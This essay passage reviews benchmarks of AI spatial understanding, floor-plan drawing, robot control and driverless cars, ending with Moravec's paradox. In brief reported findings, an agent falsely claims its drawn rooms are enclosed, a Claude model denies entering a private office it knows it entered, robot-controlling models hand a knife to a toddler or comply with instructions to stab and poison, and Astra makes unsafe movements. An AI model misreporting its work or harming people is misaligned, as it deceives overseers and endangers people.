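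Gemini's grids were fairly accurate for objects close together, with the distance right to within one square for 64% of neighbouring pairs, but far less accurate for pairs on opposite sides of the room. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had formed a series of local layouts rather than a unified one. That may be true, but a one-square allowance is also stricter for distant pairs. If a map of the whole room were consistent but stretched by 20%, it would pass for objects 2 squares apart, where the error would be 0.4 of a square, and fail for objects 8 squares apart, where it would be 1.6.

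### Answering without the video

Some of VSI-Bench's questions have predictable answers. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". Dishwashers are nearly all the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without looking at it.

To find out how much such patterns reveal, the researchers split the questions into five parts. Without using any video, they trained a language model on the text and answers of four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had answered every part. The training raised its score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMStar, a test designed to require the images, the same procedure added only about 5 points.

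Developers shouldn't train on test answers, but any questions made with the same templates have similar patterns. The researchers used the templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained a small video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. They also removed 2,768 of the test's 5,130 questions, mainly those with easily predicted answers, to make VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| Test and model | With video | Without video | Difference |
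|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Original, after training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Reduced, before training | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Reduced, after training | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

On the original test, training raised the score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing the rooms. Without the video, the trained model did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with it. The video made more difference on the reduced test. Removing the same number of questions at random left that difference at 12.4 points on average, so the increase came from which questions the researchers removed.

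Many developers now train models on spatial questions, which matters when interpreting newer scores. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports 68.8% on VSI-Bench for SenseNova-SI, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on millions of such questions. In mid-2026, people still ranked first, with 79.2%, in Wizwand's *Spatial reasoning*, a list of benchmark records. These figures do not cover Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

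SenseNova-SI did much worse on MMSI-Bench, whose questions also require combining several images but were not generated from templates. It scored 43.3%, about 3 points more than GPT-5, a general model, while people score about 97%. Familiarity with template-generated questions probably explains part of its VSI-Bench result.

### Someone else's point of view

VSI-Bench combines changes of viewpoint with memory, counting and measurement, while other tests are designed to isolate the change of viewpoint. *Beyond Recognition*, a 2025 paper by Gracjan Góral and colleagues, used 144 scenes, each with one toy figure and one object, and seven questions about each scene. GPT-4o and other models of that generation were good at identifying what was in the scene, worse at working out where things were, and worst at taking the figure's point of view. Clutter can't explain these results, because each scene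 contained only two things.

SpinBench (2026) tests how well models predict the effect of turning an object or moving the viewer. People scored 91.2%. The 43 VLMs tested were poor at rotation and tended to answer from the camera's viewpoint, as Gemini 3 Flash probably did on the hardest questions in MultihopSpatial. The questions that took people longest were also harder for the models, so at least some of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

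The models also gave contradictory answers when the researchers reworded or reversed a question. For example, if the cup is to the left of the plate, the plate must be to the right of the cup. A model that used one layout for both questions could get both wrong, but it could hardly get just one wrong. These contradictions are therefore better evidence against a single internal layout than a low score is.

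*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses cluttered photographs that contain an average of 21 objects, 12 of them only partly visible. Its 1,400 questions cover position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D shape. The researchers asked each question both with four answer options and without any.

| | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | |
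| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 40.9% |

InternVL3.5-72B scored highest on multiple choice, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on open answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small versions, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the largest, got 50.1% on multiple choice. Without the options, people's scores fell by 23 points and GPT-5-mini's by only 13. Some of the fall must therefore come from how hard the open questions are to answer precisely or to mark, rather than from models having relied on the options.

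Most SpatiaLab questions can be answered from a single view, so the benchmark tests only some of what a model needs to combine several. A model also needs to infer what no view shows. In one test from *StateSight* (Lin, 2026), models counted the cubes in a drawing of a stack, including the hidden ones that hold up the others. Thirty people averaged 68.8%, while GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%. The models' written explanations often left out the hidden supports. However, Lin had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and limited it to short answers, so it could probably have done better.

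### From photographs to a floor plan

The most direct test of the whole ability comes from Andon Labs, which has agents draw floor plans of real apartments from photographs. The first version, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), gave models about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments. The models had to draw walls in black, doors in green and a red dot in every room so that a program could read the drawings.

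Most of the models did no better than a baseline made from typical floor plans, which other models had drawn without seeing any photographs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4 beat this baseline but still did far worse than people. Letting models work as agents, with the chance to look again and redraw, hardly helped. OpenAI's Codex looked at all the photographs, wrote a program to draw the plan and submitted the result without looking at it. Claude Code did revise its drawings, but reported that every room was enclosed when some were not.

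Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in May 2026, uses only agents. They work through the 50 apartments one after another and keep a notepad, in which they can record strategies and common patterns for later apartments. A program compares each plan with the real one in six ways:

| What the program compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Which rooms connect to which | 50% |
| How many doors each room has | 20% |
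| Share of possible connections that exist | 10% |
| Number of rooms | 10% |
| Number of doors | 5% |
| Orientation of the doors | 5% |

The first and largest part is the number of connections that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in either. If s is the weighted total and b is the baseline's total, the natural way to put the result on the published scale is (s − b)/(1 − b), which gives the baseline 0 and a perfect plan 1.

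In May, the best model was GPT-5.5, with 0.362. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, exactly the human score.

| | Score, late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |
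| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 was not yet on the leaderboard. The best scores had been rising by about 0.04 a month, so a newer entry may well pass the human score. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for reasoning about physical scenes, did no better than the baseline, whereas Google's general models came first and third. This is some evidence for the first view, although the general models are also newer.

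The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human score understates people's ability. In the first version, people connected the rooms correctly in every plan they drew, but some plans had the rooms in the wrong order of size. Petersson and colleagues explain that their program can't tell a kitchen from a bedroom, so it identifies rooms by size, largest first. A mistake about size can therefore make correct doors count as wrong.

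Suppose an apartment has four rooms, which the program numbers from largest to smallest as living room (1), bedroom (2), kitchen (3) and hall (4). Doors connect the hall to the living room, the hall to the bedroom and the living room to the kitchen, so the program records 1–4, 2–4 and 1–3. Someone then draws a plan with every door correct but the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom. A visitor could still use it to reach any room, but the kitchen is now room 2 and the bedroom room 3, so the program records 1–4, 3–4 and 1–2. Only one of the five distinct connections appears in both plans, so the largest part of the score falls from 1 to 0.2. Everything else still matches, and the weighted total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. If the baseline's total were 0.3, the published score would be 0.43, well below Carbon's.

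The second version has the same six parts and weights, and apparently the same way of identifying rooms. Its human score, like the first version's, covers only 12 of the 50 apartments. Andon Labs reports that models of all levels score about 90% on the number of rooms, and that the better ones stand out in identifying which rooms connect. So Carbon has almost certainly made progress on connections, but its score doesn't show that it draws floor plans as well as a careful person. A better comparison would have several people draw all 50 apartments and identify rooms by their function instead of their size.

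The score also ignores some of what people need from a layout. The program treats rotated and mirrored plans as equivalent. Rotation is harmless, since no photograph shows which way is north, but a mirrored plan would send somebody left to a kitchen that is on the right. This is the same mistake as putting the bookcase on the wrong side of the desk. The score also leaves out furniture, the shapes of rooms and distances in metres. A floor plan doesn't show what the objects in the rooms are for either, and a cook has to know which knob controls which ring of the hob. SFI-Bench tests what models know about the function of objects as well as their position.

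### Is there a map inside the model?

People who expect general models to learn layout can point out that the photographs came without depth measurements or camera positions, and that the best score rose by more than half in five months. Those who favour explicit maps can reply that the agents produced one, since a floor plan is an explicit map. But the task required the floor plan, so drawing it doesn't show that the agents use one when they answer an ordinary question about an apartment.

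Results on ordinary questions have changed as the models have. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better with a correct grid than without one. MindCube, a 2025 test, shows a scene in a few views. Researchers raised a small model's accuracy on it from 38% to 61% by training the model to draw a map and then reason about it, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 71%. SenseNova-SI later scored 85.7% on the same test after training on a much larger collection of spatial questions. The additional data may have given it a good internal layout, or just more practice with questions of this type.

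None of these tests comes close to requiring the metric map that Davison wants. Blueprint-Bench 2 covers only the upper layers of a scene graph, the rooms and the links between them, so a robot with a perfect floor plan would still have to find the mug. VSI-Bench does require estimates in metres, but people are poor at these and still have no trouble working in a kitchen. They seem to manage with a rough idea of the whole place and a precise view of whatever is in front of them, which fits Davison's qualification that the geometry has to be accurate only locally.

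Researchers could test whether an explicit map helps by giving one model the same photographs of many new places and having it answer questions directly, after drawing its own map, or with a map from a reconstruction network such as VGGT-Ω. The questions would all be about viewpoints that no photograph shows, and mirrored answers would count as wrong. If the model did as well without a map as with the supplied one, engineers would have little reason to build a map into the system, at least for answering questions.

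Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the answers came from one layout, so the researchers should also check that the answers are consistent with each other. If a model puts the lamp 2 metres from the desk, the desk 2 metres from the bookcase and the lamp 7 metres from the bookcase, no room could match all three answers. The researchers could also move one object and show the model a single new photograph. A model with one layout should change all its answers about that object and keep its other answers the same.

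With an open model, researchers could look for the layout directly. They would first train a probe to read an object's position from the model's internal vectors, then alter those vectors to place the object a metre further left. If the model's answers about distance, direction and routes all changed to match, the model would be using something like a map, even though no engineer had built one. If only its answers about distance changed, it would more likely have learned a separate method for each type of question.

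## Does visual understanding carry over to robots?

A model that can draw the floor plan of an apartment may still be unable to carry out physical tasks there. Until recently, general models used with robots mostly acted as planners. They broke an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into steps, and a separate system trained on robot data, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), carried out each step. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can also choose the robot's movements. Within weeks, researchers found that it outscored purpose-built VLAs.

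If this ability comes from general training on text and images, it is strong evidence for the first view, and it weakens the claim that a machine has to learn about scenes by acting in them. But a robot's success rate depends on how well it sees, decides and moves. A robot may knock over a glass because it misjudged where the glass was, failed to treat the glass as something to avoid, or chose a good path and followed it clumsily, so clumsiness alone is poor evidence that a model has misunderstood the scene.

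### Look, move, look again

The demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon sets a fallen mug upright and puts a napkin in it shows how a general model controls an arm. Rao published the prompt, which sets up a loop:

1. Argon receives a picture from the camera on the robot's wrist and a file with the hand's position. Besides the grid of table positions, software has drawn a cross where the jaws will meet, brackets that show how wide they are open, and a line along the object's longest side.
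2. Argon writes one sentence about what it sees, then a command. It might tell the hand to point straight down, turn 35 degrees to line up with the napkin, and close 1.5 centimetres above the table.
3. Ordinary software converts the command into movements of the joints.
4. Argon looks at a new picture to see what happened, and chooses the next command.

Argon decides at the start how often to look. A simple job takes two to four commands. For a harder one, it can stop the hand 4 centimetres above the table and check that the jaws are on either side of the object before it grasps. The most delicate jobs take up to 20 commands. Some of those commands move the hand until it touches something, so Argon doesn't have to judge the last few millimetres visually.

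A model can control a robot through commands such as "grasp" and "place", which engineers wrote in advance and which handle part of the task. It can also specify each position of the robot's hand, or write a program that runs the robot without further help. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared two of these methods at Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers. A two-armed robot had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. The robot succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes when the model, Astra, wrote a program that detected the objects, built a 3D scene and planned the arm's path. It succeeded in 90% when Astra looked at the camera images and steered the arm itself.

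Eighteen successes against six is too large a difference to be luck. The losing method, which used an explicit 3D scene, was good at finding the right object. Most of its failures came from its rules for handling objects, which didn't cover unusual shapes such as clamps. A 3D scene with a better method of grasping might have done as well, so the result isn't clear evidence against the second view.

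Steering by eye is slow and expensive. Each of Toropov's episodes cost about $5. The Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds for one round of reasoning. At that rate, a hundred rounds would take about half an hour. The article also reports that Astra once took four hours to put a pen in a pen holder, at a cost of $55.

Some jobs require faster commands than general models can issue. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A general model can avoid this limit by writing a fast program or by giving directions to a separate walking controller. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, says in Williams' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that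 Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

### Astra against purpose-built models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They used RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, and ran each task 50 times. In each round Astra received three camera pictures, the positions of the arms and its own earlier notes, but no depth measurements. It had no ready-made command for picking things up. It gave a target position for one or both hands, and software with no learned parts worked out how to move the joints.

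Astra had a higher average success rate than all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of the 40, and with Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
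| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra's overall lead is small, and it had help from a prompt that described each task and how it was scored, which the robot models did not get. The differences between kinds of task are larger and more informative. Astra solved 40% of the tasks in which the robot had to work out an equation and arrange the answer, while the robot models solved almost none. On a task that involved inserting tubes into a rack, Astra never succeeded, while DM0.5 succeeded 59% of the time.

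Several of Astra's failures look like failures of movement. In a task based on mahjong, it could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best robot model completed 90%. It also scored zero at noughts and crosses, and ignorance of the rules can't be the reason. Other failures are harder to classify. Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one, perhaps because it failed to detect that the tower was in the way, or perhaps because it misjudged how much room the arm needed. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their observations whether the cause was a lack of physical knowledge, limited perception or the way Astra was connected to the robot.

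This favours the first view on deciding what to do and the fourth on doing it, but GPT-5.5's results complicate that conclusion. In May, GPT-5.5 was the best model at drawing floor plans in Blueprint-Bench 2, but on RoboDojo, with the same controls as Astra, it succeeded only 0.9% of the time. A model can evidently be fairly good at working out how rooms connect and still be nearly useless at guiding a hand to a block. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore wasn't just a better grasp of apartment layouts. Williams points to one possible explanation, which is that Astra was also much better than earlier models at making 3D models of things such as a car's transmission.

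Looking again after each movement helps. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which Astra had picked up the right object and repeated them with the camera pictures or the robot's movements altered. Astra succeeded in all eight when the pictures were upside down, in six when they were mirrored, and in four when the software reversed the directions of movement. In one of those four, it wrote in its notes that it had forward and back the wrong way round. It succeeded in three when every movement ended about 10 centimetres from where it had aimed. These numbers are rough because there was only one attempt per scene, but a model that acted only on its first view of the scene would have failed nearly all the altered versions.

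Astra also coped with a blocked view, which had been a problem for π0.5. When the tube in one hand hid the rack, Astra moved the camera on the other wrist to look. It was able to apply one line of general advice from its prompt to a particular rack, though it didn't discover active perception for itself.

Showing Astra how to do a task gave mixed results. On 340 matched scenes from RoboDojo, a single demonstration in pictures lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and one described in text lowered it to 12.9%. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. In the pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. But in one comparison in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 65 of 80 trials without demonstrations and 77 of 80 with them. Demonstrations probably help more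 when a model fails by choosing the wrong actions than when it chooses the right ones but carries them out too inaccurately.

Tests on real robot arms show the same weakness in precision. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes one in which Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. An error of a few centimetres can still land the block in the bowl, but it makes the puzzle piece miss its slot. Zhang and colleagues also began testing on real robots but stopped after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

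### Combining a general model with a VLA

If general models decide well and VLAs move well, combining them should work better than using either alone, and there is some evidence that it does. 数智前线 reports that when Astra checked a VLA's proposed movements before the robot made them, the success rate in one test rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra corrected the target and moved the gripper into a good position before π0.5 took over. This combination succeeded 48% of the time on selected RoboDojo tasks.

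But a poor supervisor can make a good VLA worse. Berman and colleagues tested this with models from before Astra. Overall, the VLA did better alone than with a general model overruling it. With the best supervisors, it did almost as well as it did alone, and they helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself. Without a VLA, the general models completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove.

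Chinese robot companies that tried Astra broadly agree that it is good at understanding and at planning long tasks, but slow, expensive and unable to do fine manipulation, the business outlet 第一财经 reports in *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026). Several are building software that uses Astra to plan and their own models to control movement. This division of labour doesn't settle the argument between the first and fourth views, because a later general model might learn to do both jobs. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams he thinks that is entirely possible.

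### Robot dogs and humanoids

In tabletop tasks, everything is within reach and mostly within view. A robot that walks has to find things and keep track of where it is.

In August 2025, eight researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, formed two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). None of them were experts in robotics, and only one team was allowed to use Claude. In the second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved Claude's commands.

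Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The result is striking as a measure of programming but is little evidence of scene understanding, because the tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor, and Claude detected the ball with a standard, outdated recognition program instead of interpreting the camera images itself.

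The last task, fetching the ball, did depend on following a scene as it changed. Claude got the robot behind the ball and knocked it roughly towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller succeeded after some practice. They noticed when the ball was rolling off course, worked out how their last push had caused this, and adjusted the next one. The human teams' own programs also failed, so the fair comparison is with a researcher with more robotics experience, who wrote a program that worked. Claude struggled to turn what it saw into movement quickly enough, which is what we would expect under the fourth view for a system with little practice at acting.

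Berman and colleagues tested models that only had to steer a four-legged robot while a walking controller moved its legs. The eleven tasks included finding a red ball behind obstacles, returning to the start after the landmarks had disappeared, and describing the layout of an arena after exploring it. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Models still failed when a task required a stable memory of the space or knowledge of their own position. In a task with invisible walls, where the robot had to remember where it had been blocked and try another way, Opus 4.7 scored 3%, down from 15% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

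These are failures to keep track of a place, and they favour the second view more clearly than anything in the tabletop tests. A SLAM system would have recorded the robot's position and every spot where it had been blocked. Newer models may need less of this help. The Galbot Team found that Astra followed 92% of route instructions in one simulated test and located the target object in 82% of trials in another, ahead of the other systems tested. But Astra took long detours while searching, possibly because it didn't remember well where it had already looked.

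Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested walking and handling objects together. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, on ten household and industrial tasks. The model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The score gives partial credit for incomplete attempts.

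| Model | Score out of 100 | Complete successes in 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal without disturbing a package in every navigation scene. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

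The order of difficulty for these models is nearly the reverse of the human one, since a child finds laundry much easier than an abacus. The beads of an abacus are in known positions and slide in one direction, so code that a model has written to move them keeps working. A shirt on a chair has a new shape every time, and the shape changes as soon as the hand touches it. To pick up the shirt, the model has to judge where it will hold together and how it will hang, and then correct the grip as it slips. Laundry therefore tests both the prediction that the third view emphasises and the handling skill that the fourth emphasises.

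The design also gives a little support to the fourth view, because models learned from their own attempts before the test. But they learned by writing notes and code, with no change to their weights, which is closer to keeping a notebook than to a kitten learning to use its eyes.

### From 25% to 43% in three months

Scores like these go out of date quickly. Playground, whose index ranks systems that control robots, has tracked five sets of tasks since January 2025. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25%. By late November it had reached 43%. Playground offers evaluations to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in attention to such rankings, but scores have also risen sharply since September in tests run by others.

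Precision improved too. Playground found no measurable progress on tasks that require it in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds of beating a rival then rose 21-fold in three months. Zhang and colleagues tested the September version of Astra, so their figure of 4% for precision may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

Real robots are still far behind. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses physical robots, the top general model completes only one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, apparently including the failed attempts. If so, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50, and most of the expense comes from the nine failures for every success. Long tasks are especially difficult because every step has to succeed. A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a ten-step task only 11% of the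 time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Improving its accuracy on each step to 99% would raise that to 90%.

This is why Playground can project that, if progress continued at the rate since September, the top system would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the average rate of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. It is too early to treat the faster rate as a trend, because it is based on three months of data and much of the rise came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared within eight days of each other.

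Playground argues that the jump came from AI companies beginning to train their general models specifically for robots. It points out that these models control robots largely by writing code. Across 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually did better with robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two orders were identical). But the newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores would predict.

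In the index, a difference of d points between two systems means that the odds of the higher one outscoring the other are:

odds = 10^(d/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher with robots than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about 9. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points higher than predicted, which multiplies its odds by about 3. Adding general intelligence scores to the prediction makes almost no difference. Gemini 4 Carbon is close to its predicted level. It improved greatly on Gemini 4 Argon at coding but gained only 70 points with robots.

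These figures show that something besides coding and general ability improved, but Playground accepts that public results can't identify what. Training on robot data is one explanation, and better training on images, 3D models or operating computers by sight could have had a similar effect. In June, Ilie and colleagues wrote that Claude's progress in Project Fetch had come from general scaling rather than a concerted effort to improve its robotics. They were writing about Opus 4.7, so the policy could have changed before Fable 5.2.

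If the November models improved without robot data, visual understanding carries over to robots to a surprising degree, which strongly supports the first view. If they improved because they practised on thousands of simulated robots, the fourth view was right about what was missing, even though a general model did the learning. Gemini 4 Carbon's results fit the second possibility slightly better. It equalled the human score for floor plans in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both rank above it for controlling robots.

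### Good behaviour in text, mistakes in a room

A robot needs to notice when it shouldn't act. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in two versions of six everyday scenarios. In one version, the models read a description of the situation and answered in text. In the other, they controlled a simulated robot and had to work out for themselves what was going on.

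The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest kind of Claude model, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures don't indicate how often a household robot would do this.

The contrast between the two versions is still useful, because the models' values and knowledge were the same in both. A sentence such as "a toddler asks for the knife" already supplies the two facts that matter. In the simulated room, a model has to detect the toddler, identify the knife and infer that one is about to reach the other, while carrying out a task. Brooks made the same complaint in 1991 about programs that received neat statements chosen by researchers. The result counts against any version of the first view in which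 knowledge learned from text applies automatically to an environment. It is less of a problem for the version in which more training would fix this.

At least one failure in the study came from poor decision-making rather than poor perception. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied having done so in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A model that suspects it has been in the office has perceived enough to answer honestly.

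RoboHarm, a test on real robot arms, separates the decision to act from scene understanding even more clearly because its instructions were openly dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialised robot model called MolmoAct2 refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Better vision would not have helped, so a robot's safety record doesn't measure how well it understands scenes.

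### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulators, but driverless cars have operated on public roads for years, and Waymo's record is the largest. According to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. This is Waymo's own analysis, but luck is an unlikely explanation over that distance.

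Waymo's cars combine cameras with laser and radar sensors that measure distance directly, and they use detailed maps prepared in advance. They don't rely on a general model that reasons about pictures for several seconds. Their record is therefore good evidence for part of the second view, that a machine with measured geometry and a map can act safely in a complicated place, at least when the task is as well defined as driving.

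On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several of them had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but its cars kept working on city streets.

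The car that tried to pass the patrol cars had presumably detected them, since it was steering round them, but it missed their purpose. A person would understand that a line of police cars across a freeway means everyone has to stop, even if there are gaps between the cars. A VLM could probably explain this from a photograph, but the Claude models' behaviour with the toddler is a reason to doubt that it would always act on the explanation.

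Closures like this one account for a tiny share of 270 million miles, so they hardly affect the injury rate. A car can avoid nearly all collisions by tracking the objects around it and predicting where they are likely to move next, without understanding why the road ahead is empty.

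## What the difficulty of vision says about general AI

People sometimes treat mistakes like the one at the closed freeway as evidence that general AI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, is a long way off. Their argument has four steps:

1. Seeing and understanding a place is easy for people and hard for machines.
2. General intelligence includes the things that people find easy.
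3. Machines therefore lack an important part of general intelligence.
4. General AI must therefore be far off.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth also depends on machine vision improving slowly. The second step needs correcting, because people born blind have general intelligence without vision. They still know a great deal about places and objects from touch, hearing and moving around, so the argument works better when it is about understanding the physical world rather than images.

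### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, choosing a move is easier than picking up the piece.

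Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine those skills, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing that they don't notice the work it takes, as they do with long multiplication, which they are bad at.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this but argues that evolution can't have stored much knowledge of the world in people's genes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold less than a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Evolution must therefore have worked mainly on how the brain learns, and each child still has to learn to see. Erdil estimates that a brain performs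 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years or so. Training the leading AI models already took at least as many operations, and far more data. If people are still better at seeing and moving, their brains probably have better ways of learning those skills.

Erdil argues that for a skill to be hard for machines to copy, it must be old, and getting better at it must have helped animals to survive and reproduce. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do, so age alone isn't enough. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Selection has also left most people with similar levels of these skills, which is why they look easy. Few people are ten times as good as others at crossing a cluttered room, whereas one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore takes a wide gap between typical and top performers as a sign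 that AI will take over a task early. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate much of mathematics and scientific research before plumbing, car repair or surgery.

### Which tasks count?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that it seems true because of the tasks AI researchers find interesting.

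Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 250 are easy for both people and AI, 250 are hard for both, 250 are easy only for people and 250 are easy only for AI. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. If they discuss 200 tasks from each group that is easy for only one of the two, and 20 from each of the other groups, then 200 of the 220 human-easy tasks they discuss, or 91%, will be hard for AI. Moravec's paradox will look like a law even though there is no pattern in the full set of tasks.

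This is a strong objection to using the paradox for forecasting, but robots still struggle with laundry. The humanoid test in which models mastered an abacus and failed at laundry fits the paradox very well, but it had only ten tasks, all chosen by a testing company. A fair test would draw tasks at random from a record of what people do all day, then measure how well people and machines perform each one.

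Object recognition used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox, and Narayanan points out that people stopped mentioning it after the breakthrough of 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that breakthrough in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, LeCun blames the delay on a lack of powerful computers and labelled images.

### Plenty of text, few recordings of action

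LeCun's remark suggests another explanation for the paradox. AI may have learned to write before it learned to tidy up because people had published trillions of words but had rarely recorded what folding a shirt involves.

The history of object recognition supports this. Machines learned to recognise objects about a decade before they produced important new proofs, once ImageNet had supplied the labels. Age alone would suggest the opposite order, because animals have needed to recognise things for far longer than people have done mathematics. But a shortage of data can't explain Moravec's original examples. The checkers programs of his time did well without a large collection of text because the game has a few exact rules. A shortage of recordings also doesn't fully explain why robots are clumsier than children.

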